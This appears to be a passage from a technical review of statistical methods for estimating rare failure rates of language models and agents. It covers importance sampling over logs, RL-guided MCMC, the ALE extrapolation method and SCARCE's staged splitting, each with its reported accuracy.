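Language models make the problem worse because every token contributes a ratio. If the ratio for each token has a variance of only 0.001, a transcript of 10,000 tokens has an average squared weight of about 22,000. Angell and colleagues propose the same product of ratios for conversations with several turns, but only as future work.

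A critic can help by correcting its prediction one step at a time. If $W_t$ is the product of the ratios up to and including step $t$, the estimate from one logged run is

$$\hat u=v(s_0)+\sum_t W_t\bigl(v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t)\bigr),$$

with $v$ equal to 1 at failure and 0 at a safe finish. This is unbiased for any critic if the action probabilities are correct. Steps that don't change the predicted risk add nothing, and early changes are multiplied by only a few ratios. But the largest change in a rare failure often comes near the end, where the product is longest.

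The log must also contain the actions that the new agent might choose. If the old agent ran at temperature zero, it always chose its most likely action, so the log provides no evidence about the alternatives. A log is most useful when the update changed only a few decisions, since the ratios for all the others are 1.

### Accepting some bias

Some methods accept a bias to reduce computation. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino reject importance sampling because its variance can be unbounded. They use reinforcement learning to find a likely failure, then make small random changes to the surroundings to produce more failures. They estimate the logarithm of the failure rate by moving gradually from ordinary runs to failing ones.

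The method needs a measure of how far each run is from failure, such as the distance between two aircraft. Lipkis and Agogino tested it on two simple problems and observed a small upward bias that shrank as the sample grew. Converting the logarithm back into a probability adds more upward bias. If the error in the logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 65% too high on average.

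Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate from versions of a model that fail more often. Their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), uses the difference between a model before and after safety training to define a series of versions with rising failure rates. In their opening example, they picked four versions by hand and drew a straight line through the logarithms of the failure rates. This took 4,096 rollouts, roughly 87 times fewer than direct counting. They then extended the line back to the original and the safety-trained model, and both estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the rates from direct counting. They acknowledge that this accuracy was partly luck.

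The full method replaces the hand-picked line. It spends 1,024 labelled rollouts on a single version, which it chooses by scanning unlabelled outputs. It gets the slope of the line from the failures themselves. If $a$ measures how far a version has moved towards failure and $p_a(y)$ is its probability of writing output $y$, then

$$\frac{d\ln u}{da}=\text{average over failing outputs of }\frac{d\ln p_a(y)}{da}.$$

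The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so its relative growth is a weighted average of the relative growth in each of those probabilities. The models' token probabilities give the growth for each output, so there is no need to measure a second version.

ALE assumes that the line stays straight back to the model of interest. In the opening example that distance was 5.5 units, where one unit is the change made by safety training, so an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7. As a safeguard, ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the rollouts fail or if fewer than two do. It also uses the same rollouts to calculate an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't assume a straight line but can miss kinds of failure that the altered version rarely produces.

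Across 41 tests with versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 ALE estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. In one programming task, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared in the altered version's batch. The importance-sampling estimate for that task was 77 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. On two other targets, ALE's estimates were eight times too low and five times too high. All the tests used short pieces of code, not agents that act over many steps.

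Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use learned scores to set the stages for splitting. The final stage is a high-scoring region that only approximates the true failures, so they correct its probability:

$$P(\text{failure})=P(\text{region})\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of runs in the region that are real failures, and recall is the share of all real failures that fall in the region. If 0.2% of runs land in the region, half of those are failures, and the region contains 80% of all failures, the failure rate is 0.125%. If the region contained only 40% of all failures, the rate would be twice as high. When failures are rare, recall is as hard to measure as a judge's miss rate.

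Wang and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on chat conversations in which an attacker tried to get a model to break its rules. For the conversations, the average error was 2.6%, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of these conversations. The researchers obtained the rare failure rates by multiplying these success rates by an assumed share of attackers among all users, as low as 1 in 1,000. The test is therefore weaker evidence about rare behaviour than the final probabilities suggest.

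Applying the method to another kind of attack with the old precision and recall gave an error of about 42%. Measuring precision and recall again on labelled data from the new attack reduced the error to 2.93%.

SCARCE has a guarantee that holds even if the developer stops at an early stage. If no stage's pass rate is too high on average, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate exceeds 20 times the probability it is meant to measure. The guarantee doesn't limit underestimates, so an estimate of zero would always satisfy it.
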